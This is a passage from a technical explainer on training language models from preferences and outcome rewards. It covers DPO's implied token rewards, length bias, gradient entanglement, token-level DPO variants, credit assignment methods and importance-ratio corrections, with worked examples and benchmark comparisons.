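The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the intractable constant $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and maximises the probability of the recorded preferences:

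$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u)\big], \qquad u = \beta\,\big(\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\big)$$

Here $\ell(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the log-ratio of policy to reference for a whole response.

This derivation is exact. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the data covers every pair of responses, and the model can represent any distribution, $\pi^*$ minimizes the loss. But a real dataset contains only a few responses per prompt, and the loss depends only on their probabilities, so it does not determine how the policy divides the remaining probability among other responses.

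The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the margin $u$ is a difference between two sums. DPO therefore implies a reward for each token, equal to $\beta$ times that token's own log-ratio of policy to reference. In the gradient, every token of the preferred response has weight $\beta\,\sigma(-u)$, and every token of the rejected response has weight $-\beta\,\sigma(-u)$.

### What an implied token reward measures

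*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO again at the token level, where each token $a$ after a prefix $s$ can earn its own reward $r(s, a)$. The optimal soft Q-function gives the value of choosing a token, including KL penalties, when all later choices are optimal. The optimal policy is a softmax of these values divided by $\beta$. A language model also produces its probabilities with a softmax, and the paper proves that token rewards and optimal Q-functions correspond one to one, so every language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some token reward.

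That includes an untrained model. For any policy $\pi$, the token reward $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ makes $\pi$ optimal. The result therefore does not show that a model has learned which tokens people value. For that, one needs to know what the log-ratios measure:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s, a) + V(sa) - V(s)$$

Here $V$ counts only future reward, so it is zero for a finished response. If the whole reward is given at the last token, the implied reward of every earlier token is only a change in lookahead value.

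The earlier A/B example shows the consequence. In it, a good second token earns a reward of 1 and a bad one earns 0. The table gives the optimal policy's log-ratios for the example's four responses, with totals calculated from unrounded values.

| Response | Reward | First token | Second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 1 | −0.64 | +1.61 | 0.97 |
| B, good | 1 | +0.39 | +0.59 | 0.97 |
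| A, bad | 0 | −0.64 | −0.59 | −1.22 |
| B, bad | 0 | +0.39 | −1.61 | −1.22 |

The two successful responses have the same total but divide it differently among their tokens. The log-ratio of A is negative even in a successful response, because success is less likely after A than it was at the start. The good token gets the same reward in both places, but its log-ratio is much higher after A, where the reference model was less likely to write it. A log-ratio therefore depends on what else the model could have written and does not measure the token's own merit.

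Preference data does not determine how to divide the reward among tokens. For any function $\Phi$ of the prefix $s$ that is zero for finished responses, we can add $\Phi(sa) - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each token $a$. Over a whole response, these additions sum to $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for every response to the prompt $x$. Rafailov and colleagues use this to show that all such token rewards have the same optimal policy and predict the same preferences. In the A/B example, rewards of 0 for A and 1 for the good token are equivalent to rewards of −0.29 and 0.73.

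The log-ratios themselves are unique at the optimum. Summing them up to a prefix $s$ and multiplying by $\beta$ gives $V(s) - V(x)$, the score that exact guided decoding needs. An ordinary reward model trained on finished responses can score prefixes arbitrarily, but a policy's probabilities for all complete responses determine its next-token probabilities, and therefore its prefix scores. Rafailov and colleagues show that searching for high reward with the optimal values amounts to searching for likely text under the optimal policy. With a DPO-trained Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters, keeping the five most likely partial summaries during decoding raised the win rate against human-preferred Reddit summaries by 10 to 15 percent. Keeping more than five made the summaries very long and lowered the win rate, which suggests that the trained policy was some way from the optimum.

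Rafailov and colleagues also looked at individual tokens. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The implied rewards of the wrong tokens dropped, while those of the other tokens hardly changed. This fits the theory, since a factual error lowers the expected outcome at the point where it occurs. However, the evidence is a few examples they inspected by eye. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, cite later work in which the implied rewards put too much weight on punctuation and line breaks.

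### Sums that grow with length

If training raises the log-ratio of every token by 0.01, a 1,000-token response gains 10 nats and a 100-token response gains 1. When preferred responses are longer on average, a small increase on every token therefore easily widens the margin. This effect disappears at the exact optimum, where the total log-ratio is $(R - V(x))/\beta$ at any length, so the bias comes from the data and from stopping training before the optimum.

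One repair, R-DPO, builds in a length penalty. Subtracting $\alpha|y|$ from the reward and repeating the DPO derivation adds $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the margin. Length then accounts for part of the preference for a longer response, and the policy has less left to explain. SimPO instead replaces the implied reward with the average log-probability per token and drops the reference model:

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\Big]$$

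The constant $\gamma$ is a margin that the preferred response has to exceed. A token in a long response now has less weight than one in a short response.

SimPO no longer aims at the KL-regularised optimum. In the A/B example, its loss gives the two successful responses equal probability, although the reference model writes one five times as often as the other. Only the starting point and limited training keep the policy near the original model. In *TGDPO*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct until the loss stopped falling. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4 Turbo, SimPO's win rate fell from 39.8 percent with its usual settings to 4.6 percent. The win rate of DPO, which keeps a reference model in its loss, also fell, but much less, from 41.7 percent to 30.7 percent, about the same as the model's 30.6 percent before preference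 training.

Dividing by length does not reliably shorten the output either. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared SimPO with DPO on models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. SimPO's answers were 13 percent longer than DPO's with a Mistral model and 8 percent longer with a Llama model. After a statistical correction for length, SimPO still had the higher win rate, at 20.0 against 12.9 percent with Mistral and 28.0 against 16.9 percent with Llama. In all four of Zhu and colleagues' settings, which used models with more prior training, SimPO's uncorrected win rate was lower than DPO's.

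### Probabilities that fall together

A larger margin does not require the preferred response to become more likely. The loss also decreases if both responses become less likely and the rejected one falls further. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, call the cause gradient entanglement. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. One small DPO step changes them by approximately

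$$\Delta \log \pi(y_w) \approx C\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_l) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is positive. The margin never shrinks, but if the inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\|g_w\|^2$, both probabilities fall, and if it is larger than $\|g_l\|^2$, both rise. With $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$, $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$ and an inner product of 5, for example, the changes are $-C$ and $-4C$.

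The inner product is large when the two responses share many tokens. Yuan and colleagues analyse a pair that differs in one token in the middle. The contexts before that token are identical, so the two updates cancel there. The preferred choice gains probability at the differing token, but the shared tokens after it lose probability in the preferred response. Suppose a shared token has probability 0.9 after the preferred text and 0.8 after the rejected text. The gradient of its log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability, so the preferred response pushes the score up by 0.1 and the rejected one pushes it down by 0.2. If the contexts are similar enough for both pushes to act on the same score, the token becomes less likely. The analysis assumes that shared tokens are more probable after the preferred choice, which may not be true of every pair.

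Yuan and colleagues tested the prediction by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. When the responses were single words, "Positive" or "Negative", the preferred one became more likely. Adding "sentiment" to the end of both made the preferred response less likely, and adding "sentiment based on my judgement" instead lowered its probability further. Training Mistral 7B with DPO on Reddit summaries, where the paired responses differ more, still lowered the probabilities of both.

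Several methods add the log-likelihood of the preferred response to the objective, and in the same experiments that response's probability did rise. But giving $g_w$ more weight also makes it harder for the rejected response's probability to fall. Yuan and colleagues show that weighting $g_w$ relative to $g_l$ by $\|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$ satisfies both conditions for any pair. In the numerical example this ratio is 1.5, so if $g_l$ keeps its weight, the changes become $+C$ and $-1.5C$.

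A preferred response can correctly lose probability during training. At the exact optimum, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds $V(x)$, the lookahead value of the prompt. In the A/B example $V(x)$ is 0.557, so a response with reward 0.2 should become less likely even if it was preferred to one with reward 0. Rafailov and colleagues also note that the average log-ratio over responses from the reference model equals $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, so it is negative once the policy differs from the reference. Practitioners often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses first, and if it matches them well, their average log-probability has to fall as the policy moves away from it.

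When DPO training lowers the probability of the preferred response, the harm depends on where that probability goes, which the DPO loss does not control. The drop is hard to defend when the preferred response is a correct proof or a demonstration from a stronger model. For safety data, the greater concern is that a harmful rejected response can become more likely even while the margin between the two responses grows.

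### Early tokens

DPO gives every token in a pair equal weight, but a model is usually least certain at the start of a response, and its first choices constrain the rest. Xiao and colleagues call this mismatch the reward-generation gap. They argue that the many later tokens dilute the contribution of the early ones to the summed reward, and that early mistakes spread through the response. The claim about early mistakes relies on exposure bias, for which the evidence is mixed.

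Their fix, POET, cuts the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and leaves the loss unchanged. They prove that comparing prefixes of equal length has the same optimal policy as comparing whole responses if the comparison uses the lookahead value at the cut. This follows from the partial sums above. In practice, however, POET keeps the label of the complete responses, which can be wrong for the prefixes. If "A, good" beat "B, bad" and the trainer kept only the first token of each, DPO would raise the probability of A, even though the lookahead value is higher after B (0.732) than after A (0.268).

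Such reversals seem uncommon at the lengths POET uses, because the shorter response stays whole. Xiao and colleagues completed the truncated responses with a model and scored the results with a reward model. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4 to 98.5 percent of cases, depending on the model and data. They also found that the quality difference between preferred and rejected prefixes appears early and then levels off.

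With DPO, POET raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 12.9 to 24.7 percent for the Mistral model and from 16.9 to 28.4 percent for the Llama model. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-corrected rate rose from 65.9 to 70.4 percent, but the uncorrected rate fell from 63.3 to 58.2 percent. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the model's win rate fell from 36.3 to 29.1 percent.

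These results do not isolate the effect of the early tokens, because POET also makes the two responses equally long. This removes the length effect of the previous repairs, and DPO models trained with POET wrote shorter answers. Length does not fully explain the gains, since adding POET to SimPO improved both base models while making their answers longer. A direct test would give early tokens more weight without changing the lengths.

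### Token-level variants

Other methods alter the token terms of the loss. Zeng and colleagues' version, TDPO, starts from a separate objective for each prefix in the dataset: the expected advantage of the next token under the reference model, minus a KL penalty. The solution is the earlier rule that scores each prefix by its expected reward $M$ instead of its lookahead value, so TDPO does not target the exact optimum. The new loss subtracts from the DPO margin

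$$\delta = \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)_{y_l,\,t} - \beta \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big)_{y_w,\,t},$$

where each term compares the two models' full next-token distributions at one position. A second version, TDPO₂, halves this correction and treats the preferred response's part as a constant, so that training only limits the drift on the rejected response. On Anthropic's dialogue data, Zeng and colleagues report an accuracy of 67.3 percent for TDPO₂ and 59.4 for DPO, with more varied output.

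TGDPO, by Zhu and colleagues, first trains an ordinary DPO model, then uses its implied token rewards $\hat r_t$ as weights in a second run. The second run multiplies each token's log-ratio by $1 + \alpha \hat r_t$ in the preferred response and by $1 - \alpha \hat r_t$ in the rejected one. Normalising constants now appear at every prefix, and they do not cancel because the two responses have different prefixes. Zhu and colleagues drop them, arguing that they do not depend on the policy and that the sigmoid is increasing. Dropping them preserves the direction of improvement for a single pair but not the optimum when preferences are uncertain. If people prefer $y_w$ 73 percent of the time, the best margin is 1 without the constants and $1 - c$ with them, where $c$ is their net contribution.

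Zhao and colleagues object that fixed weights become outdated, since in their measurements the tokens with the largest implied rewards changed considerably during training. Se-DPO therefore recomputes the weights at each step. A small network computes them from the size of each token's implied reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that position, and they average to one within each response. Zhao and colleagues justify this by calculating that the margin estimate is least noisy when each weight is proportional to the size of the true token reward divided by its noise variance. They acknowledge that the normalising constants do not cancel here either, and that the method depends on one of many equivalent ways to divide the reward among tokens.

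Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, go furthest by changing the preference model itself. Their method, TBPO, assumes a Bradley–Terry comparison at every position $t$ between the $t$-th tokens of the preferred and rejected responses, each following its own prefix. A correction factor, from a small network or a KL estimate, accounts for the difference between the prefixes. They prove that, under these assumptions, the loss recovers the optimum of TDPO's objective.

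The assumptions are strong, because people never compared those tokens and the same position in two answers may concern different things. TBPO also assumes that the probability that one text beats another is the product of the probabilities at each position. For two equally good two-token responses, that gives $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ in each direction, so the probabilities of the two possible outcomes add up to 0.5 instead of one. The loss averages over positions up to the end of the shorter response, so it changes how length is treated, as POET does.

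The table compares the variants with DPO. Cells with two numbers show results for preference labels from two different reward models. The TBPO score is an average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning, for the better of TBPO's two versions.

| Variant | Tested by | Model and benchmark | DPO | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDPO | Li and colleagues | Qwen2-7B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 29.4 | 25.9 |
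| TDPO | Li and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 25.9 | 23.4 |
| TGDPO | Zhu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 30.4 / 36.2 | 34.3 / 40.5 |
| Se-DPO | Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 30.4 / 36.2 | 42.6 / 43.3 |
| TBPO | Nguyen and colleagues | Mistral 7B, six-test average | 59.3 | 61.0 |
| TBPO | Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, six-test average | 66.2 | 70.5 |

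The TDPO rows come from *2D-DPO* (2024), in which Li, He and colleagues tuned the settings of every method, including DPO. In their tests, TDPO no longer had the advantage that its inventors had found, although its scores on other benchmarks were mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found that TDPO scored below DPO on Mistral and above it on Llama.

Tuning $\beta$ can matter as much as weighting tokens. When Zhu and colleagues lowered DPO's $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01, its win rate rose by 6.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.7 on Arena-Hard. In the same setting, TGDPO scored 2.2 and 3.9 points higher than the better DPO run. Zeng and colleagues had set DPO's $\beta$ to 0.1 in their sentiment experiments, following the official code.

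Se-DPO has the largest gains, measured against a DPO baseline that uses the better $\beta$. Freezing its weights after a brief warm-up left only 0.8 and 2.1 points of the Arena-Hard gains, so continually updating them appears to matter. Its answers were about 20 percent longer than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2, but with one set of labels it still led DPO 47.4 to 38.2 percent after correction for length. On MT-Bench, which grades answers out of ten, its score fell from 8.0 to 7.4 with one set of labels and from 8.2 to 6.9 with the other. In the first case, its weakest categories were reasoning, coding and mathematics.

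All four variants derive their token terms from the same whole-response labels, which cannot identify a unique token reward. Li and colleagues added new information by having GPT-4 score each sentence of a response, then weighted the log-ratios by those scores. With scores for helpfulness alone, the Arena-Hard win rate was 29.8 percent for Qwen and 26.7 percent for Llama, compared with 29.4 and 25.9 percent for DPO. With five criteria, it reached 30.3 and 27.0 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so even scoring sentences directly brought no clear gain over a tuned DPO on this test.

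## Giving one reward to many tokens

When reinforcement learning scores only the finished response, the score doesn't show how much each token contributed to it. Estimating these contributions is called credit assignment. REINFORCE and GRPO skip this step and give every token in a response the same advantage. The gradient is still correct on average, but it gets noisier as responses get longer.

### How the noise grows

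Suppose a response has $T$ tokens, each 0 or 1 with probability 0.5, and each token has its own logit, the score that sets its probability of being 1. The reward equals the first token, so the other tokens are irrelevant. With the average reward of 0.5 as the baseline, the gradient estimate for the logit of token $t$ is

$$g_t = (y_1 - 0.5)(y_t - 0.5).$$

For the first token, the estimate is 0.25 in every sample, which is also the exact gradient. For every other token, the exact gradient is zero, but the estimate is +0.25 or −0.25 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/16. The total noise variance is therefore $(T-1)/16$, while the squared signal is 1/16. Averaging over $n$ responses divides the variance by $n$, so it takes about $T-1$ responses to reduce the noise to the size of the signal. With 1,000 tokens and eight responses, the noise is about 11 times as large as the signal.

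Without the baseline, each irrelevant token would have a noise variance of 1/8, and the estimate for the first token would be noisy too. The baseline helps, but it subtracts the same number from every token's weight, so the noise still grows with $T$.

Most tokens in real text are nearly certain and add little noise. A binary token with probability 0.99 adds only 1/25 as much variance as one with probability 0.5. The noise therefore depends more on the number of uncertain tokens than on the total number of tokens. But a real model uses the same parameters for every token, so noise from irrelevant tokens also disturbs the choices that matter.

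In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, Zhang (2026) judges that uniform credit works reasonably well for single answers of 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, because few of the tokens are critical decisions. Agents that use tools over many turns often produce more than 100,000 tokens. In one software-repair experiment cited in the survey, agents averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If one bad tool call makes such a run fail, uniform credit penalises dozens of correct actions as much as the bad call.

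### Learned value models

A baseline can differ from token to token, as long as it depends only on the text before the token. Suppose $M_\pi(s)$ is the expected reward if the policy in training finishes the response from prefix $s$. In the example, $M_\pi$ is 0.5 before the first token and equals the actual reward after it. Weighting each token by $R - M_\pi(s)$ therefore gives every irrelevant token a weight of zero and removes all the noise.

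Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard algorithm of early RLHF, trains a value model to predict $M_\pi$. This network takes a prefix and outputs a predicted reward $\hat M(s)$. A formula called generalised advantage estimation turns the predictions into token advantages. If $s_t$ is the prefix before token $t$, and $R$ takes the place of the prediction once the response is complete, then without discounting

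$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = \hat M(s_{t+1}) - \hat M(s_t).$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the sum reduces to $R - \hat M(s_t)$, which gives the right gradient on average even if the value model's predictions are poor. With $\lambda = 0$, the sum includes only the next change in the prediction. This makes the gradient less noisy, but the value model's errors carry over to it.

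Suppose the value model in the example has learned nothing and always predicts 0.5. Then every $\delta_t$ except the last is zero, and a token $l$ places before the last gets the weight $\lambda^l (R - 0.5)$. With $\lambda = 0.95$ and 1,000 tokens, the first token, which is the only one that matters, gets less than $10^{-22}$ of the last token's weight.

### Sampling from intermediate prefixes

Instead of PPO's value network, VinePPO (2024) uses the average reward of $K$ new continuations, sampled from the policy at a chosen prefix, to estimate $M_\pi$. According to Zhang's survey, the next token's weight is the actual reward minus this average. Using the change between two successive averages instead removes the noise from later tokens. The survey reports that VinePPO outperformed PPO with a learned value model on the math problem sets GSM8K and MATH.

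The averages are unbiased but noisy. With eight continuations per average and a success rate of one half, the difference between two averages has a standard deviation of 0.25, which hides the effect of any token that changes the chance of success by only a few percentage points.

Sampling also takes a lot of compute. The table shows several methods applied to the 1,000-token example, using eight continuations per prefix and the changes between successive averages. The last column is the total noise variance divided by the squared signal.

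| Method | Tokens generated | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|
| One response, uniform credit | 1,000 | 999 |
| One response, resampled before and after the first token | 17,000 | 0.125 |
| 17 responses, uniform credit | 17,000 | 59 |
| One response, resampled at the start of each 50-token segment | 85,000 | 55 |
| 85 responses, uniform credit | 85,000 | 12 |
| One response, resampled before every token | 4.0 million | 0.125 |
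| 4,005 responses, uniform credit | 4.0 million | 0.25 |

Resampling is far more efficient than uniform credit if the position of the decisive token is known. If the algorithm has to search for that token, resampling before every token is only twice as efficient as uniform credit, and with 50-token segments, sampling additional full responses would work better than resampling.

Zhang notes that feeding a prefix back into a model can give slightly different results from resuming the original run, and recommends repeating identical branches to measure this noise. For agents, feeding back the text also does not return files or web pages to their state at that point. It may be impossible to tell from logs alone whether an action helped. Zhang constructs two worlds with identical logs, where the action raises the expected reward by 0.5 in one and lowers it by 0.5 in the other.

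### Credit for segments and sentences

Segment-level methods give every token in a segment the same advantage. Zhang describes two such methods from 2025. SPO cuts a solution where the reasoning moves to a new subproblem and estimates each segment's advantage from sampled outcomes. TEMPO branches the response at decision points and passes the branches' average results back up the tree. Both depend on where the cuts fall, because routine tokens get the same credit as any decisive token in their segment. In the table, the 49 other tokens in the first segment cause nearly all the remaining noise.

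In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that dividing credit more finely can make training less stable when the reward comes from human preferences. People judge whole responses, and the reward model's score is noisy, so splitting it among tokens can amplify the reward model's quirks. Their method replaces each sentence with variants, measures how the score changes, and uses those changes to divide the original score among the sentences. A small network then divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

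The shares add up to the original score, but the implementation uses them to scale each token's advantage. A scaling factor that depends on the chosen token or on later text changes the expected gradient, so the method does more than reduce noise. Chen and colleagues report more stable training and competitive alignment with preferences.

### Step-level reward models

A process reward model takes a problem and a partial solution and scores the latest step. Its training labels can come from several sources, such as the people who checked every step for Lightman and colleagues (2023). According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), training on these labels improved performance by about 8 percent over training on final answers. That result is for choosing among finished solutions, not for training a policy.

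Math-Shepherd labels a step correct if enough continuations sampled from it reach the right answer. *AutoPSV* (2024) avoids this sampling by training a verifier to predict the final outcome after every step. It marks an error where the predicted chance of success drops by more than a threshold. The verifier's training loss determines the scores of partial solutions, unlike a Bradley–Terry loss on finished responses.

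Even accurate step labels can produce a bad reward. Suppose a correct final answer earns 1 and every step that looks correct earns 0.1. A correct five-step solution then earns 1.5, but 20 harmless steps followed by a wrong answer earn 2.0. PURE (2025), another method in Zhang's survey, scores a solution by its worst step instead of the sum, so many good steps cannot make up for an error. However, the policy still optimises the step model's judgement, so an error that the model misses goes unpenalised.

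### When added rewards leave the target unchanged

The KL-regularised optimum depends only on the total reward of each response. Extra token rewards therefore leave it unchanged exactly when they add up to the same total for every response to a prompt. The additions $\Phi(sa) - \Phi(s)$ from the discussion of DPO's token rewards, with $\Phi$ zero for finished responses, meet this condition. Adding them on purpose is called potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. In text generation, every extra reward with a constant total has this form, because we can set $\Phi(s)$ to the extra reward received up to $s$ minus that constant. Without a KL penalty, the condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the totals may differ as long as the best responses stay the same.

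Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantages of any fixed policy $\mu$ can safely replace the original reward. For text, each token's advantage is the change in $M_\mu$ at that token, and the final value of $M_\mu$ is the actual reward $R$, so the advantages sum to $R - M_\mu(x)$. Adding them to the outcome reward gives $2R - M_\mu(x)$, which has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

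Using Q-values as step rewards is unsafe. Jia and colleagues give an example in which a policy first moves to state b or c and then makes a good or bad choice. One policy, $\mu$, always moves to b and would make the bad choice in either state. Its Q-value for an action is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following $\mu$, which is 0 for moving to b and 1/2 for moving to c.

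| Path | True reward | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| b, good choice | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b, bad choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c, good choice | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |
| c, bad choice | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

A policy that maximises the sum of Q-values moves to c and earns 2/3, when it could have earned 1. The sum counts the expected reward from c twice, once when the policy moves there and again when it chooses an action there. Advantages avoid this double counting, and here they equal the true rewards because $\mu$ has an expected reward of zero.

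Process reward models trained on labels from continuations estimate such Q-values, so a trainer should reward the change in their score, not the score itself. Learned estimates of these changes also contain errors. Jia and colleagues show that the resulting loss of reward is at most $2H\sqrt{C}$ times the root-mean-square error, where $H$ is the number of steps and $C$ measures how far any policy can stray from the data on which the model is accurate.

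### Rewards from log-ratios

PRIME (2025) obtains token rewards without step labels. *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes PRIME as training a separate language model $\pi_\phi$ on responses labelled right or wrong, so that the total log-ratio of $\pi_\phi$ to the reference model predicts whether a response is correct. Each token then receives $\beta$ times its own log-ratio, as with DPO's implied rewards, in addition to the outcome reward. These token rewards would be changes in lookahead value if $\pi_\phi$ were optimal.

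PRIME's token rewards add up to the learned model's score for the whole response. If that score depended only on whether the answer was right, PRIME would simply strengthen the outcome reward. But any error in the score changes the training objective, and the policy can learn to exploit the error. PRIME keeps retraining $\pi_\phi$ during the run, which takes extra memory and computation. Wu and colleagues also say that PRIME biases the advantages by normalising all the token rewards in a group together.

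Wu and colleagues' method, SPRO, drops the extra model and uses the log-ratios of the policy being trained. It adds up the log-ratios from the start of the response to token $t$, multiplies the sum by $\beta$, subtracts the group's average at the same position, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage. They justify this with the soft Q-function theorem of Rafailov and colleagues, which also covers untrained models.

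In the expected gradient of the extra term, the part of the sum before token $t$ averages out like any baseline because it depends only on the prefix. The token's own log-ratio remains, and it pushes the policy to increase its next-token KL divergence from the reference model. Leaving aside how the loss averages over length, the term acts on each next-token choice like a KL penalty with the sign reversed. It may speed up learning by amplifying changes that the outcome reward has already caused, but it adds no new evidence about which tokens deserve credit.

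### Whether step-level supervision is statistically necessary

Outcome rewards can contain enough information to identify the relevant token from a few responses, even when REINFORCE's estimates are noisy. Suppose a learner uses the fact that exactly one of the 1,000 tokens in the example decides the reward. It can rule out any token that ever differs from the reward, and each response rules out about half of the remaining irrelevant tokens. After 17 responses, the chance that any irrelevant token is left is below 1 percent. REINFORCE needs about 999 responses just to bring the noise down to the size of the signal.

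Jia and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for fixed datasets. Their method chooses the step-reward function whose sums best fit the observed total rewards. With $n$ responses of $H$ steps and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate functions that contains the true one, the error in any policy's estimated reward is at most of order

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. Here $C$ is the largest factor by which the policy takes any action in any state more often than the data does. Up to powers of $H$, this matches what is possible with a reward for every step. They conclude that any practical advantage of step-level supervision probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms.

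The result is surprising because an overestimate at one step could cancel an underestimate at another. But if many paths pass through the same state, their earlier and later parts combine in many ways, and the errors cannot cancel in every combination.

Text generation lacks this structure when the state is the full prefix, because only one path leads to each prefix. $C$ then becomes a ratio of whole-response probabilities, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their analysis of DPO. If a policy makes each token of a 1,000-token response 1 percent more likely, $C$ is at least about 21,000. Guarantees for step-level supervision contain the same factor, so the comparison between the two still holds, but neither is useful at that length.

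Results are less favourable when the learner must also explore. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs only about $H$ times as many episodes as a comparable method with step rewards, provided that one fixed distribution covers the states and actions of all the policies. It also constructs a two-step problem with $d$ unknown parameters, where the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy grows as $d^2$ with step rewards but exponentially in $d$ with only the total reward. The construction is a worst case and does not resemble a language task, but it shows that outcome rewards are not always enough for efficient learning.

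### Comparisons with uniform credit

Wu and colleagues report that SPRO's test accuracy was 12.9 percent higher than GRPO's and 7.2 percent higher than PRIME's. SPRO matched their performance with 29 percent of GRPO's GPU hours and 15 percent of PRIME's. If both figures refer to the same level of accuracy, PRIME took almost twice as many GPU hours as GRPO to reach it.

Other methods use entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, to decide which tokens matter. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods after 1,000 training steps. The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that averages the loss over all tokens in a group and raises the upper limit on importance ratios.

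| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 36.83 | 45.26 |
| DAPO | 38.34 | 46.97 |
| DAPO, training only on high-entropy tokens | 38.83 | 47.43 |
| Entropy bonus added to the advantage | 37.45 | 46.15 |
| Archer, looser clipping for high-entropy tokens | 37.01 | 45.63 |
| HAPO | 40.62 | 50.04 |

HAPO, the method of Liu and colleagues, leads DAPO by 2.3 and 3.1 points. But it also changes the sampling temperature and how it calculates the group advantage and clips importance ratios, so token weights alone may not explain its lead. Training DAPO only on high-entropy tokens is a cleaner test, and it gained 0.5 points on both models and 0.2 on Qwen3-8B. These gains are smaller than the 0.56 points that solving one more of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 would add to the average of the six tests.

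Entropy also measures how uncertain a choice is, not how much it affects the outcome. In the binary-token example, all tokens have the same entropy, so weighting by entropy would leave the noise unchanged.

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *Token-Level Policy Optimization* that their method took half as long to converge as GRPO and DAPO. The method combines a new rule for linking rewards to tokens with a selective KL constraint. Zhang recommends testing the rule separately, with the same model, data, optimiser and sampling budget. A further control, shuffling the token weights within each response, would show whether their placement matters.

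Outcome rewards avoid much of this difficulty because they need no value network or step labels and add no step reward that could change the training objective. A trainer can reduce their noise by sampling more responses, which was sometimes the better use of computation in the sampling table. Zheng and colleagues, of Alibaba's Qwen team, leave value models out of their formulation because they found reliable ones "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain by general and scalable methods. This is a judgement from experience, but the team did train a 30-billion-parameter model stably with whole-response rewards and a group-mean baseline, in experiments that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours.

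The evidence for assigning credit more finely is stronger for agents that act over many turns. Zhang cites a 2024 study, ArCHer, in which PPO with one reward per episode failed to learn effective multi-turn behaviour, while a method that assigned credit first to turns and then to tokens succeeded.

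## Per-token and whole-response corrections for off-policy samples

When an older or slightly different version of the model wrote the responses, the exact correction weights each response by the product of its tokens' importance ratios. Most algorithms instead weight each token by only its own ratio, which works only while the two policies are very close.

### Where the difference comes from

As before, $\mu$ is the policy that wrote the responses, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy in training, and $s_t$ is the prefix before token $t$. Since $\mu$ runs in the inference engine, which writes the text, let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ stand for the same parameters in the training engine, which computes the gradients. Zheng and colleagues split each token's importance ratio into two factors:

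$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{training–inference discrepancy}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

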